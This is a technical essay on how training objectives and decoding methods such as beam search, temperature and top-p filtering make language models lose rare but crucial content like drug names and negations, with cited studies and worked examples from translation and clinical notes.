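Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to test whether models underestimate rare text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* by building an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it and compared the new models' probabilities with the original model's on 500,000 fresh sentences.

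The new models gave the fresh sentences too little probability. Some shortfall was certain, because the average of $\log q-\log p$ over sentences drawn from $p$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which cannot be positive. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which this inequality does not guarantee. After about five passes through the data, one model gave almost exactly the right probability to every sentence it had trained on, rare or common, but it still underestimated fresh ones. More training data reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

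LeBrun and colleagues found that the missing probability had gone to ill-formed sentences, not to the most common ones. So a shortage of data seems to make a model spread probability too widely rather than favour stock phrases. The models were small by current standards, and a rare sentence may consist entirely of common words, so the size of the error may not carry over to drug names.

### Label smoothing and the output layer

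Developers of translation models often use label smoothing, which changes the loss itself. Ordinary training treats the token in the human translation as the only correct one. Label smoothing gives it a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and spreads the remaining $\varepsilon$ evenly over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is then lowest at

$$q(y)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p(y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token with a true probability of 0.3 ends up at 0.27, and a token that never occurs gets about 0.000003. The tokens keep the same ranking, so greedy search makes the same choice at each step.

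Smoothing may change which output beam search picks, because beam search compares whole outputs. If each token loses a tenth of its probability, an unusual name that needs five tokens keeps 59% of its probability, while a one-token word keeps 90%. Suppose the name has a true probability of 0.55 and a common one-token word has 0.45, with the rest of the sentence the same. After smoothing, the name has 0.32 and the common word has 0.41, so beam search without a length correction would pick the common word.

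This follows from the formula but is hard to see in published scores. Eikema and Aziz used beam search on systems trained with and without smoothing. On the test text, the average score on METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality, was 29.7 with smoothing and 28.6 without it. An average like that could improve even if the system lost more names.

The layer that produces the probabilities can also put some words at a disadvantage. The model represents the context as a list of numbers (a vector) $h$ and each token $i$ as another vector $x_i$. A token's score is the dot product $h\cdot x_i$, usually plus a small constant, and a higher score means a higher probability. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that a token can never be the most probable if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A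 vector inside the hull is a weighted average of the vectors at its corners. If we ignore the constants, its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

Demeter and colleagues estimated which words lay inside the hull in small language models, then recorded the highest probability each word reached in the training text. In one model with 50-number vectors, the average was 0.004% for the 500 best-placed words inside the hull and 44.3% for words outside it. In a stronger model with 200-number vectors, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%. The handicap was much smaller in larger and better models.

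Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for tokens that can never be the most probable output and applied it to 150 public models. The seven language models had no such tokens. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had some, but nearly all were stray characters and other noise. Only two were recognisable word stems, and the model could spell those words with other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and found none. A drug name usually consists of several tokens that also occur in other words, so the output layer is unlikely to be the reason a model loses it.

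### When the correct answer is improbable text

A model that has learned the true word frequencies can still write the wrong drug name. Suppose a doctor says "hydroxyzine" in a muffled recording. The audio fits that word three times better than "hydralazine", but doctors say "hydralazine" five times as often. The correct probabilities are then 3/8 for "hydroxyzine" and 5/8 for "hydralazine", so the word the doctor said is the less probable one even though training worked perfectly. Word frequency matters most when the input is ambiguous. If the recording were clear enough to favour "hydroxyzine" by a thousand to one, its probability would be 99.5%.

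McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for this effect in tasks where the input fully determines the answer, so the answer's frequency should not matter. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same kind of task but varied the text that was the correct answer. GPT-4 got the following shares right.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
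| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin, a children's word game, into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Some of the improbable answers were jumbled word lists, which are much stranger than anything in a clinical note, but another cipher experiment is closer to the loss of a drug name. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a less likely word that differed by at most two letters. Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "monument" into "moment" and "otters" into "others". The rest of the sentence was often perfect, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

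Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reduce the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests with OpenAI's o1. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers, which suggests that they were harder for it to produce.

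That was two years ago, and the strongest models now make few mistakes on simple tasks of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. Only 20 errors remained in the 3,000 answers given with high reasoning, and the experiment cannot show whether they leaned towards familiar numbers because it did not vary how common the correct number was.

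The best recent evidence comes from models that read images of text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) shuffled the inner letters of some words in printed documents, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and asked 15 systems to extract the text. The table shows how often some of the systems wrote the normal word instead of the shuffled one on the English pages.

| System | Shuffled words restored to normal |
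|---|---|
| Traditional character recognition | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.6% |

The letters were legible, so these models overrode what was on the page. Shuffling some words also led to errors on the others. One model made 7.3 times as many errors on the untouched words as it did on a clean page.

Lee and colleagues attribute the rewriting to the strength of each model's expectations about language. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit that explanation well, because it is a capable general model but copied as literally as the traditional software. The prompt also didn't ask the systems to preserve misspellings, and many users would welcome the corrections. However, a model that has never seen a real drug name may not be able to distinguish it from a misspelling.

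### Training on preferences

To train a chat assistant on preferences, developers have people, or other models, rate its answers. A reward $r(y)$ summarises the ratings, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward while keeping the new model $\pi$ close to the model it started from, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the reverse divergence, so the new model can drop an answer at a limited cost. The best solution is

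$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model that summarises consultations gives "takes a blood-pressure tablet" a probability of 0.6 and "takes hydralazine" 0.4. If both earn the same reward, nothing changes. If raters find the vague version easier to read and its reward is higher by 0.2, then with $\beta=0.1$ its odds grow by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$. The probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. If the raters value the drug name and the difference goes the other way, the name rises to 0.83. Preference training sharpens the distribution towards whatever the reward favours, so it can rescue rare content as well as remove it.

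Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. In their model, the reward is the answer's true value plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Putting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among answers of equal true value, the new model raises the old probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. In the food example, the mode had probability 0.30 and the four negated versions had 0.70 in total. If the raters overlook the missing "not" and value all five equally, $\gamma=2$ changes these to 0.40 and 0.60, and $\gamma=4$ changes them to 0.57 and 0.43. At $\gamma=4$ the negated versions together are less probable than the mode, so adding up their probabilities no longer recovers the "not".

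*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. It estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model measured how typical the text was, so raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Predictable answers may also be clearer, in which case part of the preference is reasonable. These estimates can't be put directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

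Replacing human raters with AI judges may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges prefer text they can easily predict. The paper's own experiments show that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge.

Other stages of training don't necessarily have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which applies the likelihood loss to example answers, can bring the variety of a model's outputs closer to that of the examples, whether it starts too low or too high. But preference training reduced variety in earlier studies that the paper reviews.

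A prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers with their probabilities, which in creative writing gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers works about as well or better. Either prompt could bring up a second drug name for a doctor to consider, though neither indicates which name is correct.

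### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a small or fast model on text written by a larger one, a method called distillation. In translation, the larger "teacher" typically translates the training sentences with beam search, and the "student" learns from these translations instead of the human ones. If the teacher gives the correct rare word a probability of 0.4 and a common wrong word 0.6, beam search will tend to write the wrong word every time. The student's ordinary likelihood loss is then lowest when it gives the correct word no probability, so the word's probability falls from 0.4 in the teacher to near zero in the student. Training on random samples from the teacher would have preserved the 0.4 probability.

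Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation* that the town of Newmarket occurred three times in their Chinese-to-English data, and the human translators got it right each time. The teacher model translated it as "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite", so the student model trained on its output was never shown the correct name.

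The students in the study were non-autoregressive translators, which predict all the words of a sentence in parallel to save time. Distillation helped them overall. In English-to-German translation, the average probability a student gave to the correct translation of a word rose from 74.3% when it trained on human translations to 76.3% when it trained on the teacher's. But better teachers made the students worse on rare words and better on common ones.

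To remedy this, Ding and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the student towards the word choices in the human translations. The term dominates at the start of training and fades out by the halfway point. The figures below are the average probabilities for the correct translation of low-frequency words.

| Language pair | Teacher | Student | Student with added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 73.0% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
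| Chinese to English | 66.2% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Japanese to English | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.1% |

The student recovered more than half of its deficit in each case, and overall translation quality rose slightly. The fix needs the original human translations, so a developer who has only the teacher's outputs can't use it. It also can't take the student far past what the human data contain.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words*, tried two other ways of using the human text. They trained the student on the original data before the distilled data. They also distilled in reverse, using a model to translate the human-written target sentences back into the source language, which keeps the rare words in the text that the student learns to write. Both methods reduced errors on low-frequency words.

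Distillation can also make a student's confidence misleading. *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence* (2021) found that distillation raised confidence by reducing the variety of words in the data. Confidence matched accuracy better in one type of student but much worse in another. A system that relies on low confidence to flag doubtful drug names would fail more often with the second type.

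### Changing the loss

A developer can give some words more weight in the loss. If an error on token $y$ counts $w(y)$ times, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$q(y)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}w(y')\,p(y')}$$

The earlier recogniser gave "hydralazine" a probability of 0.65, "hydroxyzine" 0.30 and other names 0.05. If each name is one token, and "hydroxyzine" has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1, the probability of "hydroxyzine" rises to 0.56 and it becomes the top choice. But in a hundred recordings just like this one, the original recogniser would write the correct name 65 times and the reweighted one only 30 times. The change makes sense only if missing "hydroxyzine" does more than twice as much harm as missing "hydralazine".

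Weighting words only by their rarity is poorly suited to this problem. Both drug names are rare, so both would gain weight, and equal weights would cancel out in the choice between them. "Not" is common, so it would lose weight. Reweighting also distorts the probabilities, so a 0.56 from this recogniser no longer means the name is correct 56% of the time.

Some preference-training methods have a similar aim. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers in the training data, and another method that reweights the objective to favour unique answers. Both are meant to increase variety in creative work, but a summariser that varied its drug names would be dangerous. These methods could help with crucial content only if the definition of a good answer included getting the drug right.

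Minimum risk training drops the likelihood loss and scores the model's own outputs. Eikema and Aziz cite work on it by Shen and colleagues (2016) among attempts to let a translator learn from the text it will actually produce. The model generates several outputs for a training sentence, a loss function $L(y,y^*)$ compares each with the human translation $y^*$, and training reduces the expected loss

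$$\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,L(y,y^*)$$

The developer can choose a loss that penalises a dropped "not" heavily. But the expected loss is linear in the model's probabilities, so minimising it puts all the probability on the output with the lowest expected loss. The recogniser in the example would put all its probability on "hydralazine" if the loss treats all wrong drug names alike, and on "hydroxyzine" if missing that name counts three times as much. Either way, every sample would give the same name, and a doctor would lose the warning that disagreement between samples used to give. Mixing in some of the ordinary likelihood loss preserves part of the spread.

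Minimum risk training does little for words that the model gives almost no probability, such as "lorvastin", because it can reward only what the model generates during training, and the model will hardly ever generate that name. A developer can avoid this problem by adding the correct transcript to the generated outputs, but only if someone has recorded and transcribed the name.

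## How searching for the most probable output drops content

A model can assign substantial probability to a crucial word and still produce an output without it. Sometimes the most probable output (the mode) omits the word, so even a perfect search would lose it. In other cases the mode contains the word, but greedy or beam search doesn't find the mode. A wider search helps only in the second case, and it can make the output worse in the first.

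### Many good wordings and one bad one

In the food example, the negated translations lost because they split their probability. The more ways there are to say something correctly, the less probability an error needs in order to win. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that this can happen even to a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose an input has $N$ equally likely good outputs, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good output then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one has $\varepsilon/10$, so a bad output is the mode whenever

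$$\varepsilon>\frac{10}{N+10}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a third of the training examples would have to be bad for a bad translation to be the most probable output. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ good abstracts, a share of about $8\times10^{-30}$ is enough. The model's samples would then almost never include a bad abstract, but an exact search would always return one. A consultation can also have very many acceptable notes, so a stock phrase such as "no concerns" might need very little probability to be more likely than any one of them.

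Probability can also split at a single word, which favours vague words over specific ones. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, prove a result that applies to drug names. Suppose the training notes name the drug 70% of the time and otherwise write "medication". If the model can't tell which of five equally common drugs a patient takes, likelihood training leads it to give each name a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and "medication" 0.30. Greedy search then writes "medication", even though the five names have a combined probability of 0.70. The vague word is arguably safer, since any one name would be wrong four times in five, but the reader gets no sign that a name is missing.

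### Why short outputs win

Suppose a model translating a leaflet has reached "take one tablet a day". It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the end marker and 0.8 to continuing with a warning about alcohol, which can be worded in many ways. The most probable wording has eight tokens, including the end marker, and each has a probability of 0.8 given that there is a warning. After this opening, that wording has a probability of $0.8\times0.8^8\approx0.13$. Ending without the warning has a probability of 0.20, so the translation without it is the most probable output.

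Greedy search keeps the warning because the warning's first token has a probability of 0.64, while the end marker has only 0.2. A beam of two also keeps the finished short version, which has a probability of 0.20. The longer version loses probability with each token, falling to 0.21 after six tokens and 0.17 after seven. The short version is then the most probable output in the beam, so the search stops and returns it without the warning.

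Extra tokens lower an output's probability only when they are uncertain. The longer output ends up less probable because at each token some of the probability goes to other wordings of the same warning, while the short output has already ended. So length bias is largely another effect of splitting probability among wordings.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how strong this bias is in a real English-to-German translation system. They wrote an exact search that explores one branch at a time and abandons a partial output once its probability falls below that of the best complete output so far. Adding tokens can only lower a probability, so no abandoned branch can contain the most probable output. They ran the search on 2,169 news sentences. BLEU in the table is a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with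 a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Ordinary beam search gave usable translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones.

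An empty output can be the most probable output even when its probability is very low. If a translation has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its total probability is about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 would be more probable. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from their own translation models and checked for empty outputs. These appeared for between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair and the text, and for those sentences about one sample in the 1,000 was empty.

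Forbidding empty outputs did not remove the bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, compared with 37.0 for beam search with a beam of 10.

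Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that, for lengths up to 12 tokens, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. Longer outputs included more detail. A slightly too tight length limit could therefore exclude a detail such as a dose and still produce a sentence that reads well.

### The beam search curse

Before neural networks, a wider beam usually improved machine translation or at least did no harm. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that with neural systems, quality rose with beam width up to a point and then fell in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, reported that quality usually starts to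 fall beyond a width of about 5.

Translations lose content mainly because they get shorter as the beam gets wider. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) traces most of the loss to outputs that stop partway through a longer translation, as in the alcohol example. If a leaflet sentence ended with a warning, stopping early would cut the warning off. The paper also found that too many short sentences in the training data contributed strongly to the problem.

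Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, blame label bias. A model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after every partial output, however bad, so later steps cannot reduce the total probability already assigned to a poor opening. Eikema and Aziz instead blame the decision to search for the mode. They argue that label bias arises when early predictions are based on only part of the input, whereas a standard translation model uses the whole source sentence from the start. The alcohol example gives their view some support, because its probabilities could be exactly right and the mode would still lack the warning.

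Developers can add a fixed reward for each word to an output's log-probability instead of dividing it by the output's length. Murray and Chiang found that the word reward worked slightly better, but its best size depended on the task and the beam width. In the alcohol example, a reward of 0.06 per token would be just enough to restore the warning. Koehn and Knowles found that dividing by length raised the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths.

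### Pruned branches

Greedy and beam search can also drop a word that the most probable output contains. Suppose a model summarises a consultation in two words, with the following probabilities.

| First word | Probability | Complete outputs and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.40 | "Patient stable" 0.20, "Patient well" 0.12, "Patient seen" 0.08 |
| No | 0.35 | "No concerns" 0.21, "No changes" 0.14 |
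| Amoxicillin | 0.25 | "Amoxicillin allergy" 0.24, "Amoxicillin rash" 0.01 |

The most probable full output is "Amoxicillin allergy". Greedy search picks "Patient" first and ends with "Patient stable". Beam search with a width of two keeps "Patient" and "No", discards "Amoxicillin", and returns "No concerns". Both searches lose "Amoxicillin" because they choose among first words before computing the probabilities of what follows. "Allergy" is almost certain after "Amoxicillin", while "Patient" and "No" each divide their probability among several endings.

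A beam of three would find the allergy. But in practice, a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a rare name may rank too low to be kept when the search prunes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls this the main drawback of greedy search, which is still widely used.

Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature has a similar effect. A lower temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales, so it favours openings with many improbable endings over openings with one probable ending. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities, the chance of sampling "Amoxicillin allergy" falls from 24% to 18%. If a system squared the probabilities of complete outputs instead, the chance would rise to 32%. Karan and Du's sampler approximates this second distribution by repeatedly rewriting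 parts of a draft, and it improved several language models' accuracy on mathematics and programming problems. It needs many more calls to the model and would not help with the food example, because it favours the mode there too.

### Comparing beam outputs with samples

When beam search produces short translations, the fault could lie in the model or in the search for a probable output. To find out which, Eikema and Aziz kept the model fixed and changed only how they generated text from it. If training had made the model too brief, its random samples would also be too short.

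They compared human translations, samples and beam outputs on 6,000 held-out sentence pairs for each language pair. They looked at sentence length, single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and ordered pairs of words that could have others between them. The samples were fairly close in length to the human translations, while the beam outputs were usually shorter. On nearly all the word statistics, the beam outputs were the least similar to the training data, even when the samples were about as similar to it as the human translations were. So the model had learned these properties reasonably well, and beam search distorted them.

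They also checked how often the beam output appeared at least once among 1,000 samples for the same sentence.

| Text | Sentences whose beam output appeared among the samples |
|---|---|
| Held-out text from the training domain | 54.3% to 92.2% |
| Test text, English and German | 44.3% to 49.3% |
| Test text, English with Sinhala or Nepali | 4.8% to 8.4% |

An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Most of the beam outputs for Sinhala and Nepali test text must therefore have had a probability below 0.001. A probability that low hardly amounts to a preference, and small differences in wording can decide which output beam search selects.

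The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that a bad beam output is weak evidence of a bad model. It does not show how many names or negations beam search lost, because a distorted word count could come from repeating common words as well as from missing rare ones. It also does not show that users should take a random sample instead, since single samples were on average worse translations than the beam outputs.

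### When the mode is a sound choice

All of this depends on there being many acceptable outputs. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same kind of model for two tasks, translation and grammatical error correction. A sentence with a grammatical error usually has only a few sensible corrections, but human translators often translate the same sentence very differently.

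For grammar correction, the beam search curse did not occur. Quality levelled off after a beam width of 10, and beyond that width, beam search found the mode for every sentence. The mode had 40% of the probability on average. For translation into and out of English, quality was best at a width of 4 and then fell sharply, and even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair. Individual sentences with more varied human translations also led to more search errors, even when the researchers compared sentences of similar length.

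Speech recognition is closer to grammar correction, because a clear recording leaves little choice of words. *FlexCTC* (2025) reports that a recogniser's word error rate kept falling as the beam widened, from 13.82% at width 4 to 13.17% at width 128. The search also used a separate language model and gave a bonus to a list of expected words, so it wasn't searching for the recogniser's own most probable output. Still, the result shows that a very wide search need not be harmful in speech recognition.

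Mode-seeking decoding also protects crucial content from scattered errors. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a model that writes good 100-word stories but has a one-in-ten chance of misspelling each word. A sample would contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. The mode would have no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than a misspelling. Similarly, if a speech recogniser assigns "hydroxyzine" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among twenty garbled versions, the mode contains the correct word, while sampling would get it wrong in one transcript in ten.

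The most probable output can be wrong even when it has a large share of the probability, like "hydralazine" in the earlier example of minority probability. A wider beam, an exact search or a length correction would all return the same wrong drug.

### Current language models

The measurements of the beam search curse and those by Eikema and Aziz come from specialised translation models built between 2016 and 2022. The percentages may not hold for large language models, but the arithmetic of splitting, length and pruning applies to any model that generates text token by token.

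Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, with 1,000 instructions. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of them. Further training on complete answers greatly reduced the problem in these models but did not eliminate it, as the mode was still empty for 16% of instructions with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained this way. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with a single answer, and the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco were mostly for open-ended requests. This matches the difference between grammar correction and translation. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, similarly argues that good modes are possible but that nobody should expect them.

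Beam search with a moderate width still works well for translation. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 with NLLB-200, a specialised translation model for about 200 languages. Roughly half of the 124 target languages benefited from a width of 7. The researchers left out very wide beams because earlier studies had found that they made translations worse, so the experiment does not show whether that is still true.

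For language models that translate, *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found a beam of 5 consistently better than sampling at a temperature of 0.7. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) found a beam of 5 worse than choosing the best of ten samples. These results are compatible, because the best of ten samples is usually much better than a single one. After further training to make the model's probabilities follow translation quality, beam search did about as well as choosing among samples, with a small fraction of the computation. This training addresses the cause of the problem, but if the quality score didn't penalize a missing "not", the model wouldn't learn to avoid that error.

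Greedy search does badly with small reasoning models. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 61.7% of problems with greedy search and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. It did worse with greedy search because it easily got stuck in repetition or ran out of space. Pipis and colleagues gave such models competition mathematics and counted the responses that repeated the same long phrase at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so, as did 37% from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Several ordinary chat models rarely looped. The largest models today may loop much less, but a developer running a small reasoning model on a hospital's own computers should not assume that greedy search is the cautious setting.

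Searching harder can also hurt for reasons other than length. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested beam search in three language models with a score based on the average log-probability per token, which does not automatically favor short outputs. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. According to the paper, scores contain errors, so a search that compares more candidates is more likely to pick one whose score is too high by chance. When the search used a separate model trained to judge each reasoning step, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

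*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether more probable answers are more often correct. It compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, including medical exam questions, using open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Across questions, answers that a model gave higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, probability was on average unrelated to correctness, except in mathematics. The relation was stronger for questions that the model mostly got right. No method reliably did better than sampling at a low temperature, even when the researchers chose its best setting afterwards.

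If this also holds for clinical notes, a scribe could use low probability to flag the consultations a doctor should check most carefully. Probability would be a much weaker reason to choose one draft of a note over another, especially in difficult consultations where the drafts disagree about a drug.

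## What random sampling keeps and what it loses

A search for the most probable output returns the same text every time, so if it omits a word once, it always omits it. Ancestral sampling, the plain form of random sampling, draws each token from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A sample therefore keeps the crucial content with probability $P(C\mid x)$, which is 0.70 in the food example, no matter how many wordings that probability is divided among.

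But sampling makes more errors on common content. Suppose the probabilities are accurate for the recogniser that gave "hydralazine" 0.65, "hydroxyzine" 0.30 and other names 0.05. In a hundred such recordings, doctors said "hydralazine" 65 times and "hydroxyzine" 30 times. The mode is right for all the "hydralazine" recordings and none of the "hydroxyzine" ones. A single sample per recording gets about 9 of the 30 "hydroxyzine" recordings right, but it gets about 23 of the 65 "hydralazine" ones wrong.

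Long outputs are also more likely to contain stray errors. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, a 200-token note has a 63% chance of containing at least one. LeBrun and colleagues found that models trained on limited data do move probability from rare sentences to ill-formed ones.

Eikema and Aziz measured the combined effect in 2020. On the test text, single samples averaged a METEOR score of 22.4, against 28.6 for beam search. The gap depended heavily on the language pair. It was 14.4 points from English into German, but there was no gap from English into Sinhala, where beam search itself did poorly. These were small, specialised translation models, so their scores are a poor guide to current language models.

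### Temperature

Most systems adjust the probabilities before they sample. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.94 and 0.06. A drug name that had the 0.2 now appears in about one output in seventeen instead of one in five. If the name had the 0.8, the same setting would raise its probability to about 0.94. A temperature of 2 moves the pair the other way, to 0.67 and 0.33, but changing the temperature never changes how the words rank by probability.

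In the food example, a temperature of 0.25 has the same effect as preference training with $\gamma=4$, so most samples lose the "not". *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, but the French developer Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models. That setting looks cautious, but it reduces the probability of the word from 0.2 to about 0.0001.

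### Filters that cut off the tail

A filter removes some tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model summarising a consultation has just written "takes". It gives "medication" a probability of 0.60, "tablets" 0.20, "antihistamines" 0.10 and "hydroxyzine" 0.05, and 500 other tokens share the last 0.05 equally (each word here is one token). The table gives the rule for each common filter and its effect on the drug name, "hydroxyzine".

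| Filter | Tokens it keeps | Is "hydroxyzine" kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the $k$ most probable | yes at $k=40$ |
| Nucleus, or top-p | the most probable, in order, until $\sum p_i\ge P$ | yes at $P=0.95$, no at $P=0.9$ |
| Min-p | all with $p_i\ge m\,p_{\max}$ | yes at $m=0.05$, no at $m=0.1$ |
| Epsilon | all with $p_i\ge\varepsilon$ | yes at $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
| Locally typical | those with the smallest $\lvert H+\log p_i\rvert$, in order, until $\sum p_i\ge\tau$ | yes at $\tau=0.95$, no at $\tau=0.9$ |

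With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the filter removes the drug name because the three likelier words already have a total probability of 0.9. Min-p sampling removes any word whose probability is below a fraction $m$ of the highest probability, $p_{\max}$. With $m=0.1$, the cutoff is 0.06, so min-p also removes the name, which has a probability of 0.05.

Locally typical sampling compares each token's surprise, $-\log p_i$, with the average surprise, $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. In the example, $H$ is about 1.47, and "tablets" is closest at 1.61, followed by "antihistamines" and then "medication". With $\tau=0.2$, the filter would keep only "tablets". It would therefore delete the most probable word, which none of the other filters can do.

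Researchers designed these filters mainly for open-ended text such as stories. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k as protection against bizarre low-probability words. Nucleus sampling was a response to the repetitive text that greedy and beam search produced, and its set of tokens grows when many continuations are plausible. Epsilon sampling is based on the view that the far tail is a by-product of training, which leaves some probability on every token. Locally typical sampling avoids both very predictable and very surprising tokens, on the theory that people convey information at a fairly steady rate. Min-p is meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures, where nucleus sampling lets in too many unlikely tokens. All of these filters use only the probabilities, so they cannot distinguish a rare drug name from equally improbable nonsense.

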